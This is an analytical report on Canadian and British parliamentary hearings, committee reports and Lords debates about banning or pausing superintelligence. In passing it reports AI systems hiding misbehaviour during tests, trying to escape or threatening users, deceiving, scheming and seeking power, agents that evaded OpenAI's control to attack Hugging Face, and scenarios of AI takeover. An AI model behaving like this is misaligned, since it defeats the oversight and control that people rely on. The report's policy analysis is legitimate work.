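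In the next hour, Adler said OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people without testing whether it simply reinforced whatever users said. OpenAI had publicly made preventing this a priority. Adler said the tests were well known and that he had run them himself for less than a dollar. He also cited OpenAI research showing that AI systems were learning to hide misbehaviour during tests, much as Volkswagen's cars once detected emissions tests and temporarily polluted less.

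The first example says more about OpenAI than about superintelligence, though it is another reason not to count on companies to be careful.

In the Senate, Donna Dasko asked Leahy why an AI system would seek control when it had no human desire for wealth or prestige. He said nobody knew. He mentioned tests in which systems had tried to escape or threatened their users, and predicted that millions or billions of AIs would compete for resources and power. Leahy mostly described what might happen, whereas Cohen's argument about rewards is at least an attempt to explain the motive Dasko asked about.

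She then asked how such systems could gain political control in a democracy. Leahy told her to imagine that every citizen had a personal KGB agent who could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. Intelligence agents are expensive to train, but anyone with one sufficiently capable AI could copy it a million times. This scenario does not require the AI to be better than people at everything.

Hinton was more restrained than Leahy. He told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology that most experts expect AI to become more intelligent than people within the next 20 years (*Evidence*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Leahy told other senators that few experts thought superintelligence was more than ten years away. Both statements could be true, but they give very different impressions of how much time is left.

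Senator Sharon Burey asked Hinton about extinction and what kept him up at night. He began with engineered viruses, then moved to election interference and mass unemployment. Katherine Hay asked how a government could legislate for his idea of giving AI maternal instincts. Hinton said nobody knew whether it was possible. He said that people know how to prevent climate change but not how to live with something more intelligent than themselves, and that perhaps 1% of AI researchers were working on that problem. In April, Senator Chantal Petitclerc told Leahy that the maternal idea sounded like science fiction, and he agreed.

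A third Senate committee, on human rights, has been studying how AI affects human rights and economic security, including the right to work. ControlAI lists it among the committees that have heard its testimony and accepted its written evidence, but gives no date or details. The chair, Paulette Senior, and another member, Mary Jane McCallum, have signed ControlAI's statement.

On 4 May 2026, Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of Windsor, told the same committee that misleading descriptions of AI had come up in some of its earlier sessions. She urged senators to base their recommendations on evidence rather than speculation (Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights, *Evidence*, 2026). She did not name ControlAI, and her example of speculation was the promise that AI might someday cure cancer. But superintelligence does not exist yet, so senators who took her advice literally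 would have to leave it out of their recommendations.

Thomasen also told them that technologies are not inevitable and that refusing dangerous products must always be an option, a view ControlAI presumably shares.

### Could Canada make any difference?

In December, Hardy worried that other countries would get ahead if Canada left the race. Alfour had 20 seconds to reply. He said stopping would not hurt Canada because no country could control superintelligence, but the chair cut him off before he could say more.

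Barrett later asked about a treaty that Russia or China refused to join. The witnesses said that once anyone builds superintelligence, every country loses, including the one that built it. Until then, they said, countries are in a real race because they benefit from stronger systems that they can still steer.

This is a better answer than denying that there is a race, but self-interest would restrain a country only if it had some warning. Leahy and Alfour also said that people would probably fail to recognise the first superintelligent system until it was too late. A country could therefore keep racing for the benefits, intending to stop in time, and go past the point where it should have stopped. That is why Leahy and Alfour wanted to restrict the precursors to superintelligence.

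Members also heard a less ambitious proposal. Thériault said that the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, had told the committee a week earlier that a global shutdown was not yet politically feasible. The institute's head had proposed building an off-switch, the technical and legal means for countries to halt advanced AI together later. Leahy and Alfour saw value in this but did not want anyone to wait for a superintelligent system before using it.

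Sari doubted that national laws could control digital technology at all, since Canadians can use software made anywhere. He preferred to educate users. Miotti had offered two precedents for action by smaller countries: the Pugwash conferences on nuclear disarmament, which began in Nova Scotia in 1957 with money from a Canadian industrialist, and bans on human reproductive cloning, which spread after Japan and the United Kingdom acted. Sari replied that both technologies were much more tied to territory than AI.

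Cloning is also a weak comparison because no company was spending hundreds of billions of dollars on cloning people, so governments had little to give up by banning it.

Miotti had a stronger answer on enforcement. Developers of the most powerful systems need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could look for these much as they look for nuclear material. Aguirre added that manufacturers could build in controls for shutting the chips down remotely, as with a stolen phone. But a finished system is a computer file, and the witnesses in December warned that people might never be able to delete every copy. They also expected superintelligence to become easier to build over time, so looking for huge data centres may not work forever.

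Another MP, Gurbux Saini, pointed out that most of the companies aren't Canadian. Miotti acknowledged that many operated elsewhere but said Canada should still ban superintelligence at home, to protect its citizens and set an example. Such a ban would stop little current work, so its value depends almost entirely on whether other countries follow.

Senator Duncan Wilson had the same doubt. Even if Canada's allies agreed to stop, he said, it would be "like squeezing Jell-O", with companies moving to countries willing to take the risk. Leahy hoped that allies would first build a regime for checking one another's compliance, then extend it to hostile states. He wanted to reserve a right of self-defence against anyone who still refused, like the one against weapons of mass destruction. This plan goes far beyond setting a good example, and he did not say what part Canada would play.

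At the Senate social affairs committee, Senator Marilou McPhedran asked Hinton why Canada had fallen behind after launching an early AI strategy in 2017. He said Canada could not spend what the United States and China were spending, and that it should accept being a medium-sized country and work with others.

Witnesses who preferred ordinary regulation faced a similar difficulty. Piovesan recommended the flexible approaches of Britain and Singapore. When Sari asked whether these would work if other governments did something different, Piovesan admitted that they would not necessarily stop the development of human-level AI.

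### The turn to chatbots and children

Barrett told Tessari L'Allié that however catastrophic the future risks were, Canada might first have to deal with chatbots that talked people into suicide and with sexual deepfakes of children. He made a similar point to Miotti, who said that all these problems came from companies scaling up general-purpose systems they did not understand. Miotti wanted to use existing law against the present harms and to ban superintelligence.

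Brisson spoke about present harms. He said a relative in his fifties with no history of mental illness had started using ChatGPT to write a book and within six days was convinced that ChatGPT was alive. The man ended up in a psychiatric ward. In eight months, Brisson's project had collected 300 cases of psychosis, including 82 hospitalisations and about a dozen deaths. People contact a project like this when something has gone wrong, so the figures don't measure how common such cases are.

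In the Senate, Paula Simons did not take up Leahy's warning. She said she did not believe in the "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and asked Laidlaw about keeping children aged 16 and under off ChatGPT. Senators also asked about the killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because an AI company had chosen not to alert anyone about the killer. Hinton, a former Google employee, guessed that thousands of other users had equally frightening profiles.

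Witnesses sometimes encouraged the change of subject. When Leslie Church, a Liberal, asked where lawmakers should start, Tegmark recommended child safety because it was politically "winnable". He said that once governments had set safety standards for chatbots, they could add requirements about bioweapons and overthrowing governments.

It could also just be a new topic. After the February panel and a five-minute break, Barrett began the committee's next hour by asking the privacy commissioner about Chinese "spy cars".

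These differences had little to do with party. On the ethics committee, both Conservatives and Liberals moved between superintelligence and more immediate concerns, and only the Bloc's Thériault kept returning to the idea of a ban.

### The government and the committees' reports

Prime Minister Mark Carney's government created the post of minister of artificial intelligence in 2025. The minister, Evan Solomon, said in one of his first speeches in the job that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that its economy could benefit. When the MP Jacob Mantle asked Leahy about this at the ethics committee, Leahy said that deregulating Ponzi schemes was also very profitable in the short term. Thériault complained that the minister did not want to meet the committee.

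The government launched Canada's AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to study advanced AI and develop ways of managing its risks. Alfour said that, as far as he understood, the institute observed the technology but could not constrain anyone. In autumn 2025 the government held a 30-day consultation on its AI strategy, which drew more than 11,000 comments. Laidlaw told senators that many people had criticised the consultation as hurried, "and I think for good reason".

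The new strategy, *AI for All*, came out on 4 June 2026. In an interim report that month, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology welcomed the strategy's commitments to create AI-related jobs, identify priority sectors and work with other countries on safe AI. The senators did not mention any commitment in the strategy to a treaty or ban on superintelligence.

Six days after the strategy, the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would restrict social media for people under 16, require chatbot companies to limit harmful content, and create a commission to enforce the rules. The senators noted that it was not meant to regulate AI more generally. The bill deals with many of the harms that Barrett and Simons raised, but not with Leahy's warning.

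The interim report followed six meetings and testimony from 29 witnesses. It describes superintelligence as hypothetical, but notes that many experts, including some who invented critical AI technologies, warned the committee of an existential threat to humanity. This threat comes last in the report's list of risks, as it did in the UK House of Commons list of twelve challenges.

None of the report's seven recommendations mentions superintelligence. The most relevant one is for an urgent, comprehensive AI law, with compulsory testing before deployment and an independent regulator. The law would follow the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone decisions when there is a risk of serious or irreversible harm. This would remove one common argument for waiting, because experts' disagreements about superintelligence are mostly about how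 likely the harm is, not how serious it would be. But testing before deployment leaves the same gap as Tegmark's proposal.

The senators listed "collaborative action and emergency planning to mitigate the threat of superintelligence" among their priorities for later stages of the study. This is fairly close to Leahy's request for scenario planning but well short of the prohibition he wanted Canada to negotiate.

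The senators were also waiting for conclusions from other committees studying AI. Giuliani (2026), writing for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, reported that the Commons industry committee had finished its AI hearings on 16 June and expected to report in the autumn. The ethics committee's transcripts show what individual members thought of the warning, but not what the committee would recommend. The social affairs committee's final report is due by 31 December 2026.

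## How did a British human rights inquiry come to recommend a prohibition?

In July 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, six MPs and six peers, began an inquiry into how AI affects privacy, discrimination and people's chances of a remedy when something goes wrong. In September 2026 it recommended a law that would, among much else, prohibit the development of very powerful AI that might escape human control. The prohibition is a very small part of a long report, and members raised the subject more often than witnesses did.

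### Existential risk comes from the chair

At the introductory session on 2 July 2025, the chair, Lord Alton of Liverpool, read out seven draft questions for the inquiry. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, they included how far existing law protected people, what future legislation would need, and whether public and private users of AI should face different rules. None mentioned superintelligence or loss of control.

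Sir Desmond Swayne referred to two novelists' visions of the future, both with humans still in charge of other humans. He asked whether AI would bring George Orwell's, in which the state withholds information, or Aldous Huxley's, in which people have so much information that they stop thinking.

David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology at Queen Mary University of London, told members it was a mistake to see autonomous technology as inevitable, because humans are always behind its design. Anyone who wants to ban superintelligence has to believe something similar, though Leslie was not talking about superintelligence. He also wanted people to assess the effects of AI in advance. Ravi Naik, a data protection solicitor, asked what oversight there was before development, while a system was in use and after something had gone wrong. The idea of early intervention therefore came up on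 the inquiry's first afternoon, for reasons unrelated to extinction.

Alton (2025) wrote in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* that he had quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on existential threats at that autumn's hearing to show why the inquiry mattered.

The autumn's witnesses, including Silkie Carlo of the privacy campaign Big Brother Watch, had come to discuss issues other than superintelligence. Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights* reported warnings that the government's policy would not deal with harms that AI could spread very widely. According to UK Parliament, a witness complained on 29 October that the government had delayed its promised AI bill and meant it to cover "tomorrow’s models, not today’s". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to manage the effects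 of systems such as ChatGPT.

The witness feared that ministers would regulate only future frontier models, which was almost the reverse of the usual complaint about Parliament. The committee eventually asked for rules on both those models and other AI.

### A specialist on superintelligence, then a student of Bengio

On 17 December the committee first questioned three lawyers. Alton had already announced that Roman Yampolskiy would follow them and, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights transcript, named his book *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach*, so the committee had a good idea of what it would hear. The transcript shows that Alton opened the second session with Hawking's warning and asked what it meant for the human race. Yampolskiy asked for a ban, but Ethan Mollick, beside him, did not.

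The next session, on 14 January 2026, was meant to cover solutions, and Alton described its subject as regulating AI, "if it is possible". He asked each witness what their organisation did. This time a witness, Iulian Serban, raised catastrophe without being asked about it. Serban, a former student of Yoshua Bengio, was head of research and development at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to build safer AI. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that researchers kept seeing deception, scheming and power-seeking in current systems. He said that these systems, if left unchecked, could have catastrophic consequences, including loss of life, and that some deaths might already be happening.

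LawZero's alternative is a "scientist AI", which would try to understand the world but have no goals beyond its instructions. This resembles Cohen's distinction between systems that only predict and agents that plan. The scientist AI would first serve as a guardrail, a check on top of another company's less trustworthy model. But the guardrail was not yet available, so members could not ask how well it worked.

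Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who later became chair, called this "an absolutely fantastic introduction" and asked how Britain should legislate for guardrails, given that companies can ignore voluntary international standards. Serban answered with four kinds of risk:

- people deliberately misusing AI, for example to make weapons
- systems behaving in ways nobody intended, such as lying
- private data leaking or being stolen
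- users forming unhealthy attachments to chatbots, which might lead to self-harm

Only the second of the four is about loss of control, though Serban thought guardrails should deal with them all. He was also recommending the sort of product that his employer, LawZero, was building, but LawZero runs on donations and government grants, so it had less to gain than a company would.

Baroness Kennedy of The Shaws then asked whether developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on, should have specific duties to avoid risks to human rights. All three witnesses agreed. James Drayson, who runs a small British AI company, called the situation "the Wild West", because each company decided for itself which tests to run before release.

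That agreement probably contributed at least as much to the eventual recommendation as Yampolskiy's certainty did. Once members accepted that the law should cover the people who design a system, a ban on developing certain systems extended the same principle. Such a ban would not have fit naturally into a law that dealt only with misuse by customers.

### Where the right to life comes in

Everyone has a right to life, and the state has a duty to protect it. People must also be alive to exercise any other right. A human rights committee that believed superintelligence might kill people could therefore say so within its remit.

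Applying existing human rights law to a developer is much harder. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* summarises the report and explains that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities, while private companies do nearly all AI development. People could not use the act directly against OpenAI for endangering their lives. They would need to show that a public authority had failed to protect them, which would be very difficult when experts disagree about whether the danger exists. A specific prohibition would avoid this problem by putting the duty on the developer.

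Yet the committee's report concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy rather than the right to life. According to the contents page, all "other rights" share about four pages. The summary's examples are sexual deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, unfair discipline at work and facial recognition in public places. These harms were already happening, and the committee could describe who had suffered them.

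### Regulators, companies and the minister

Before the final hearing, members questioned Google's global head of human rights and then three regulators. One of the three, the Information Commissioner's Office, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". This was a reasonable argument against new privacy law, but it did not address superintelligence, which no regulator had a duty to prevent. Computer Weekly reported that at least 13 British regulators had some responsibility for AI and none was dedicated to it.

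At the last hearing, on 25 February 2026, members heard first from Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, and Ginny Badanes, who ran Microsoft's Tech for Society programme, and then from the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* lists existential risk among the subjects members raised, alongside misinformation, accountability, child safety and Britain's ability to develop its own AI. So members asked both the industry and the government about the warning before writing their report.

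The inquiry had odd witnesses for this, though. Sherman and Badanes could speak for their companies' policies, but neither built frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the witnesses in January and February.

The executives favoured international regulation of advanced AI and said they would welcome more consistent standards across countries. International rules make sense for a danger that can cross borders. They also suit a global company, which would rather follow one set of rules than many and can keep working while governments negotiate. A member who wanted a British ban could agree with the executives about international regulation and still think Britain should act first.

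The transcript of the minister's evidence, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), lists eight committee members as present. Sobel, who was chair by September, was not among them. The attendance list for Yampolskiy's evidence in December does not include Sobel either.

The rest of the committee had changed too. Of the twelve members named in the report, only Alton, Lord Murray of Blidworth and Swayne had been at the Yampolskiy session. The other nine could read the transcript, but it is hard to believe that one frightening session persuaded the committee when most of its members weren't there.

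Sobel, the committee's chair, may also have influenced the recommendation. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that he had introduced a bill against superintelligence, drafted by ControlAI. He introduced it days before the committee published its report. Sobel also wrote that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in recognising superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. He therefore had good reason to want the subject in the report, but he still needed other members to accept it. They came from three parties and the crossbenches, where peers without a party sit.

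### What the committee recommended

The committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, after ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. It wanted an AI bill that would impose heavier duties on riskier systems and prohibit some things outright.

A law firm's account on Mondaq divides the prohibitions into two groups. The first covers particular uses of AI: subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, and inappropriate profiling or use of biometric data such as face scans. The second covers the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, "which may have the capacity to evade effective human control". AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.

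The second group is unusual. The European Union's AI law already bans some uses in the first group, but it does not ban developing superintelligence. A company can stop inferring emotions without changing much else about its model, but it might have to abandon the model to comply with a ban on development.

The ban's scope depends on the words about evading control. If they set a condition, a company could build superintelligence once it had shown that the system would stay under control, which would be close to what Yampolskiy wanted. If they only describe why such systems are dangerous, the ban would cover all AGI, including AGI that its makers could control. That would affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and has been trying to build AGI for years. The comma before "which" in the law firm's summary favours the stricter meaning, but punctuation in a summary is weak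 grounds for closing down a company's main project.

The word "may" is also hard to interpret. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evaded OpenAI's control for a while, and hardly anyone would call them superintelligent. A very cautious regulator could say that many ordinary agents may be able to do the same, while a relaxed one could wait for proof that would come too late.

The committee had already decided that some things should be illegal, but in its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it asked for a public consultation on exactly what the law should prohibit. For superintelligence, those details are most of the policy. Ministers would have to decide how to recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded, for example by measuring computing power or testing for dangerous abilities. They would also have to decide whether to exempt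 safety research and who could lift the ban.

The report's evidence of the wider danger included testimony about models that nobody could fully understand or predict. The report also cited the OpenAI incident of July 2026 to show that AI systems can override instructions. The committee had finished its hearings five months earlier, so it could not question witnesses about this example, the strongest in the report. The example supports stricter control of agents more directly than it supports a ban on AGI.

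### Is it fair to say that a committee called for a ban?

A cross-party committee of twelve legislators recommended the prohibition, and neither House of Parliament has adopted the recommendation. It is stronger than any recommendation either Westminster committee made in 2023 and 2024.

"Committee calls for superintelligence ban" would be a misleading description of the report, though. The Joint Committee on Human Rights put all its prohibitions under one heading on page 64, and the next heading, on prior approval, comes on page 65. Superintelligence shares the section on prohibitions with subliminal techniques and biometric data, in a report with more than 70 pages before its list of conclusions. In its summary, the committee says only that the law should ban "the most dangerous uses of AI", and its press release does not mention superintelligence.

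Journalists also missed the committee's call to ban the development of uncontrollable AI. LBC's *UK 'ill-euipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* covered the report alongside an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower development. He feared that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm that could take over the internet. The proposed ban was directly relevant to that fear, but LBC wrote only that the committee wanted to prohibit some uses of AI. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* gave subliminal techniques and biometric data as its examples of what the committee would ban.

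A more accurate headline would be that a committee wants an AI law and a regulator, and that the law would prohibit uncontrollable superintelligence, among other things.

### Most of the report is about other safeguards

The committee's main complaint was that British law mostly applies when someone uses an AI system, making users responsible instead of developers. Developers can also pass liability to their customers by contract. Several of the committee's proposals would move responsibility back up the supply chain, and some would be relevant to the risk of losing control of AI even if ministers rejected the ban.

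| Proposal | What it would do | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Make everyone in the supply chain look for and reduce unacceptable risks to human rights | From design to use |
| Prior approval | Require permission for systems with a high risk of harming human rights | Before supply or use |
| Statutory regulator | Test systems, block or withdraw dangerous ones, investigate, punish companies and order remedies | Mostly at launch and afterwards |
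| Statutory AISI | Require developers of powerful models to submit new ones for testing | When a developer has a new model |

Prior approval would probably not cover accidents during development, which is also a gap in Canada's Bill C-27. Due diligence could cover them because it begins with design. A duty to submit models to AISI would help only if it took effect before a company gave a new model access to other computers.

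Besides watching for superintelligence, the regulator would take complaints from people, who could obtain a remedy without paying for an expensive court case. The committee also wanted companies to tell people when AI significantly affects them, and it did not accept that having a "human in the loop" makes an automated decision fair. A person who approves a computer's recommendation every few seconds may not be supervising anything, and passive loss of control could begin the same way on a larger scale.

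On international policy, the committee asked for a timetable for ratifying the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain has signed. It also wanted Britain to keep a leading role at AI summits and join agreements on safety. This is much less specific than the treaty against superintelligence that witnesses in Ottawa had requested.

### The deadline passes

By the time the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported, Andy Burnham had become prime minister and Narayan had gained influence. In July 2026 Narayan became a minister of state who attends cabinet. The committee said this continuity encouraged it to believe its evidence was still useful. It gave the government the usual two months to respond.

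The government's first reaction was polite but made no promises. MyJoyOnline's *UK lawmakers demand new law to address AI threat to human rights* quoted a spokesperson as saying that AI was advancing at an extraordinary pace and that Britain had the world's best-resourced security institute. That does not address the committee's point that companies can refuse to work with the institute.

On 15 September, the day after publication, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government did not consider a ban the right approach. Ministers were responding to a letter supporting Sobel's bill, not to the committee, but it would be surprising if they accepted a ban because the committee recommended it.

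The two months ended in mid-November. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed "with no commitments" from the government, which could mean either that the government did not reply or that its reply contained no commitments. Privacy International, which had given evidence to the inquiry, and other organisations wrote to the prime minister and Narayan, complaining that the government was still failing to regulate AI on the basis of human rights.

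Ministers came under more pressure on 18 November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also found gaps in the state's powers to examine and stop frontier models. A late response to the human rights report would not be unusual.

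## What have peers and ministers said about a moratorium, and what would the bill to ban superintelligence do?

In four exchanges between 8 January and 3 February 2026, peers pressed the government on superintelligence, and several asked it to help stop development. Ministers said they took the possibility seriously but did not say whether they would support a moratorium. The government first clearly refused to support one in September, when it declined to back a bill to ban superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced that month.

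### What peers asked for

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January. He began by citing a lecture in which Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens human extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Connor Leahy had made nearly the same three requests to Canadian MPs five weeks earlier. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech.

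The quoted remark by the head of MI5 does not mention extinction or a ban. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said the warning was about responsibility rather than "panic or science fiction scenarios". That was a fair reading, but the remark still helped Fairfax's case because a minister can't easily dismiss the head of MI5 as a campaigner.

On 29 January, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, led a debate on an international moratorium. His most distinctive argument was that the major powers want AI for military advantage but could lose control of the weapons and infrastructure they build it into (transcript, Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said that no country wanted this, including the United States and China, so even countries that distrusted one another had a reason to negotiate.

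Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former Labour defence secretary, helped lead a group of more than 100 parliamentarians who argued in December 2025 that superintelligent AI could be "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons", according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. In the Lords on 26 January, he said that a lack of regulation often impedes innovation and that many people developing AI had repeatedly asked for tighter controls.

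The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until machines had wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and people could shut them down safely. Taken literally, these conditions could make the moratorium permanent.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, raised two concerns that a moratorium on superintelligence would not address. She said AI would escape because people had designed systems in which nobody was responsible and nobody could intervene in time, not because it "suddenly becomes clever". She was also concerned about Britain's dependence on American suppliers, and mentioned a £240 million defence contract the government had just given to Palantir.

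### Treaties and test tubes

Hunt reminded peers that countries had negotiated in worse times. He cited a landmark nuclear treaty from the 1980s, presumably the 1987 one in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew. He also said that more than 98% of the world's nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention.

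Both agreements mainly covered weapons that states already had, so inspectors could watch the weapons being destroyed. Nobody has a superintelligent system yet, so inspectors would have to look for attempts to build one, and governments would first have to agree on what counts as an attempt.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. He said, wrongly, that every country had signed it within two years. Governments did act quickly, but ratification did not become universal until 2009. Their task was also easier because chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes. Specialised AI is the nearest thing to a substitute for superintelligence, and it is far from clear that the companies trying to build superintelligence would settle for it.

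The precedent peers liked best was Britain's limit on embryo research. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to examine the ethics of human fertilisation and embryology. Her committee proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on human embryos. At the time, scientists could keep an embryo alive for only about two days. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, said the rule had lasted 40 years, and Hunt added that it had become a competitive advantage for British research.

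This is a good example of legislators setting a limit before the technology reached it. But Warnock allowed research up to the limit, and 14 days is easy to measure. AI researchers have no equivalent measure, and Harding was asking for an ethics commission, not a halt. Still, her position had changed considerably since 2023, when she steered Stuart Russell back to risks that could emerge within three years. She now said there were "very real fears" that the technology could get out of control.

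### Could a moratorium work?

Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, called a moratorium "highly desirable" but did not think it possible in the short term. She said the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president and was more likely to stand in the way. She preferred to require researchers to tell the government what they were doing, and companies that use AI to report on it and submit to audits.

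Supporters of a moratorium had no real answer about Trump. Hunt admitted that these were "not exactly fertile times" for treaties, and Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, said a moratorium was the only hope, however hard it would be to agree. Strasburger's argument doesn't make an agreement more likely, but it may still be worth drafting one for a later president to sign.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, doubted that anyone could check compliance. He said North Korea had obtained nuclear weapons even though building them takes huge facilities that other countries can observe. Superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be much easier to hide, he argued, so even al-Qaeda might develop it undetected.

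Markham probably has this the wrong way round for now. Three weeks earlier Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, had pointed to the same choke points that Andrea Miotti described in Ottawa, advanced chips and massive data centres. Al-Qaeda could not obtain these unnoticed, though a government might. Witnesses in Ottawa had also warned that superintelligence would become easier to build over time, so Markham's objection may get stronger.

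Markham also thought that whoever built superintelligence first would probably take everything, and he did not want a moratorium that bound only the West. Hunt, however, had asked for an international one. The objection applies better to Fairfax's proposal, because Fairfax also wanted Britain to ban development on its own soil. It also assumes that the winner could control what it had built. Sobel later wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that a superintelligent system would be "a threat actor in its own right". Leahy and Alfour had told Canadian MPs much the same.

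Viscount Camrose, the Conservative former AI minister, said that some countries had more incentive to hurry than to be careful, and quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world.

Peers said little about China, the country people most often mention when arguing against a halt. Clement-Jones noted that China already regulated generative AI offered to the public, and complained that Britain was behind. China's rules show that it is willing to restrict AI companies, but restricting public chatbots is very different from giving up a possible military advantage.

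#### What exactly would countries halt?

Answering Hunt's question on 26 January, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable, according to Parallel Parliament. Camrose had complained that governments, companies and researchers all meant different things by AGI.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and engineer, described to peers a five-level scale from Google DeepMind, which runs from "emerging" AI, comparable to an unskilled person, to "superhuman" AI, which outperforms everyone. The scale also separates narrow systems, built for a particular task, from general ones. On this scale, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman but narrow. General AI was at the first level, though he expected the next generation of models to reach the second.

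His distinction partly answers the worry about lost benefits. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, thought moratoriums would not work and feared that rules might hold back research on how proteins cause or prevent disease. A ban on general superintelligence would not affect AlphaFold. But a general system might one day do this research much better, and patients would then lose out if nobody could build it. Supporters of a halt have to argue that the danger outweighs this loss.

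After talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Tarassenko concluded that a moratorium "would be unenforceable". He wanted the government to consult on compulsory testing instead.

Some peers doubted that the problem was urgent. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, said that more and more experts thought language models would never reach human-level intelligence without some kind of body. On 3 February Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, said most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. This argument against a moratorium is weaker than it looks, because banning something that nobody can build for 20 years would do very little harm in that time, unless the ban also covered the steps towards it.

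#### Would anyone follow Britain?

Leong acknowledged that American companies provided most of the leading AI models, so a halt in Britain alone would not stop most of the work. Hunt and others argued that Britain could still bring countries together. It had hosted the Bletchley summit, set up AISI and ranked third in the world for AI investment. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, suggested starting with the Commonwealth. Sobel later pointed out that Britain would chair the G20 in 2027.

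Supporters were encouraged that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at Davos that he would support a pause if every other company and country did too. Because of that condition, he gives up nothing by making the promise. A British government that wanted to open talks could still use it, because the country's most important AI company would find it awkward to object.

### What ministers conceded and what they avoided

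Ministers conceded more about the danger than about what they would do.

| Date | Minister | What the minister accepted | What the minister left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lord Leong | Some experts think AGI could arrive by 2030, and AI must stay "within human control" | Whether superintelligence threatens extinction, and whether to ban it |
| 26 January | Baroness Lloyd | The government takes AISI's research "very seriously" | When the promised consultation would start |
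| 29 January | Baroness Lloyd | International collaboration is "essential" | Whether to seek a moratorium |
| 3 February | Lord Leong | Some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 | When regulation would come |

The government's main answer was that Britain should regulate most AI "at the point of use", through existing regulators. This makes sense for a hospital using AI to read scans, but Clement-Jones said it could not work for a system more intelligent than its regulator. During the first debate, he interrupted Leong to ask whether the approach gave developers of general AI "a free pass".

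Leong replied that AI had several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked, "At which level are we going to regulate?" He said the government was still trying to find out, and that he personally thought it would be very difficult for a single bill to cover everything. His answer was one of the more candid ones, but it came 18 months after Labour won an election promising binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. Asked about that promise on 26 January, Lloyd would not speculate about future legislation.

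Lloyd did not mention a moratorium in her reply to the moratorium debate. She described AISI's research, Britain's work with other countries and £500 million of investment in British AI. She closed with the government's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI, and said, "This is the way that will keep us safest of all." Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, read this as dismissing Hunt's proposal. It probably was, but Britain could try to lead in specialised AI while supporting a ban on superintelligence.

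She also said that cooperation with AI companies had let AISI test more than 30 models, and called this "the best way to proceed". Tarassenko had just asked about making tests compulsory, and this was about the closest she came to rejecting the idea.

On 3 February, Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, asked when superintelligence would arrive (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Leong said some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Berger thanked him for indicating that it "is expected" within the next couple of years, which went well beyond what he had said. When she asked for regulation, he promised to "legislate where necessary", but without stifling innovation.

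Leong also said AISI tested models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception. In 2023, Russell had proposed to the Lords that developers should have to withdraw any system that crossed a red line. Leong did not say what would happen to a model that crossed one of AISI's, and AISI had no power to stop its release. Viscount Colville of Culross then asked whether Britain might copy a Californian law requiring developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk, and Leong answered with figures on skills training.

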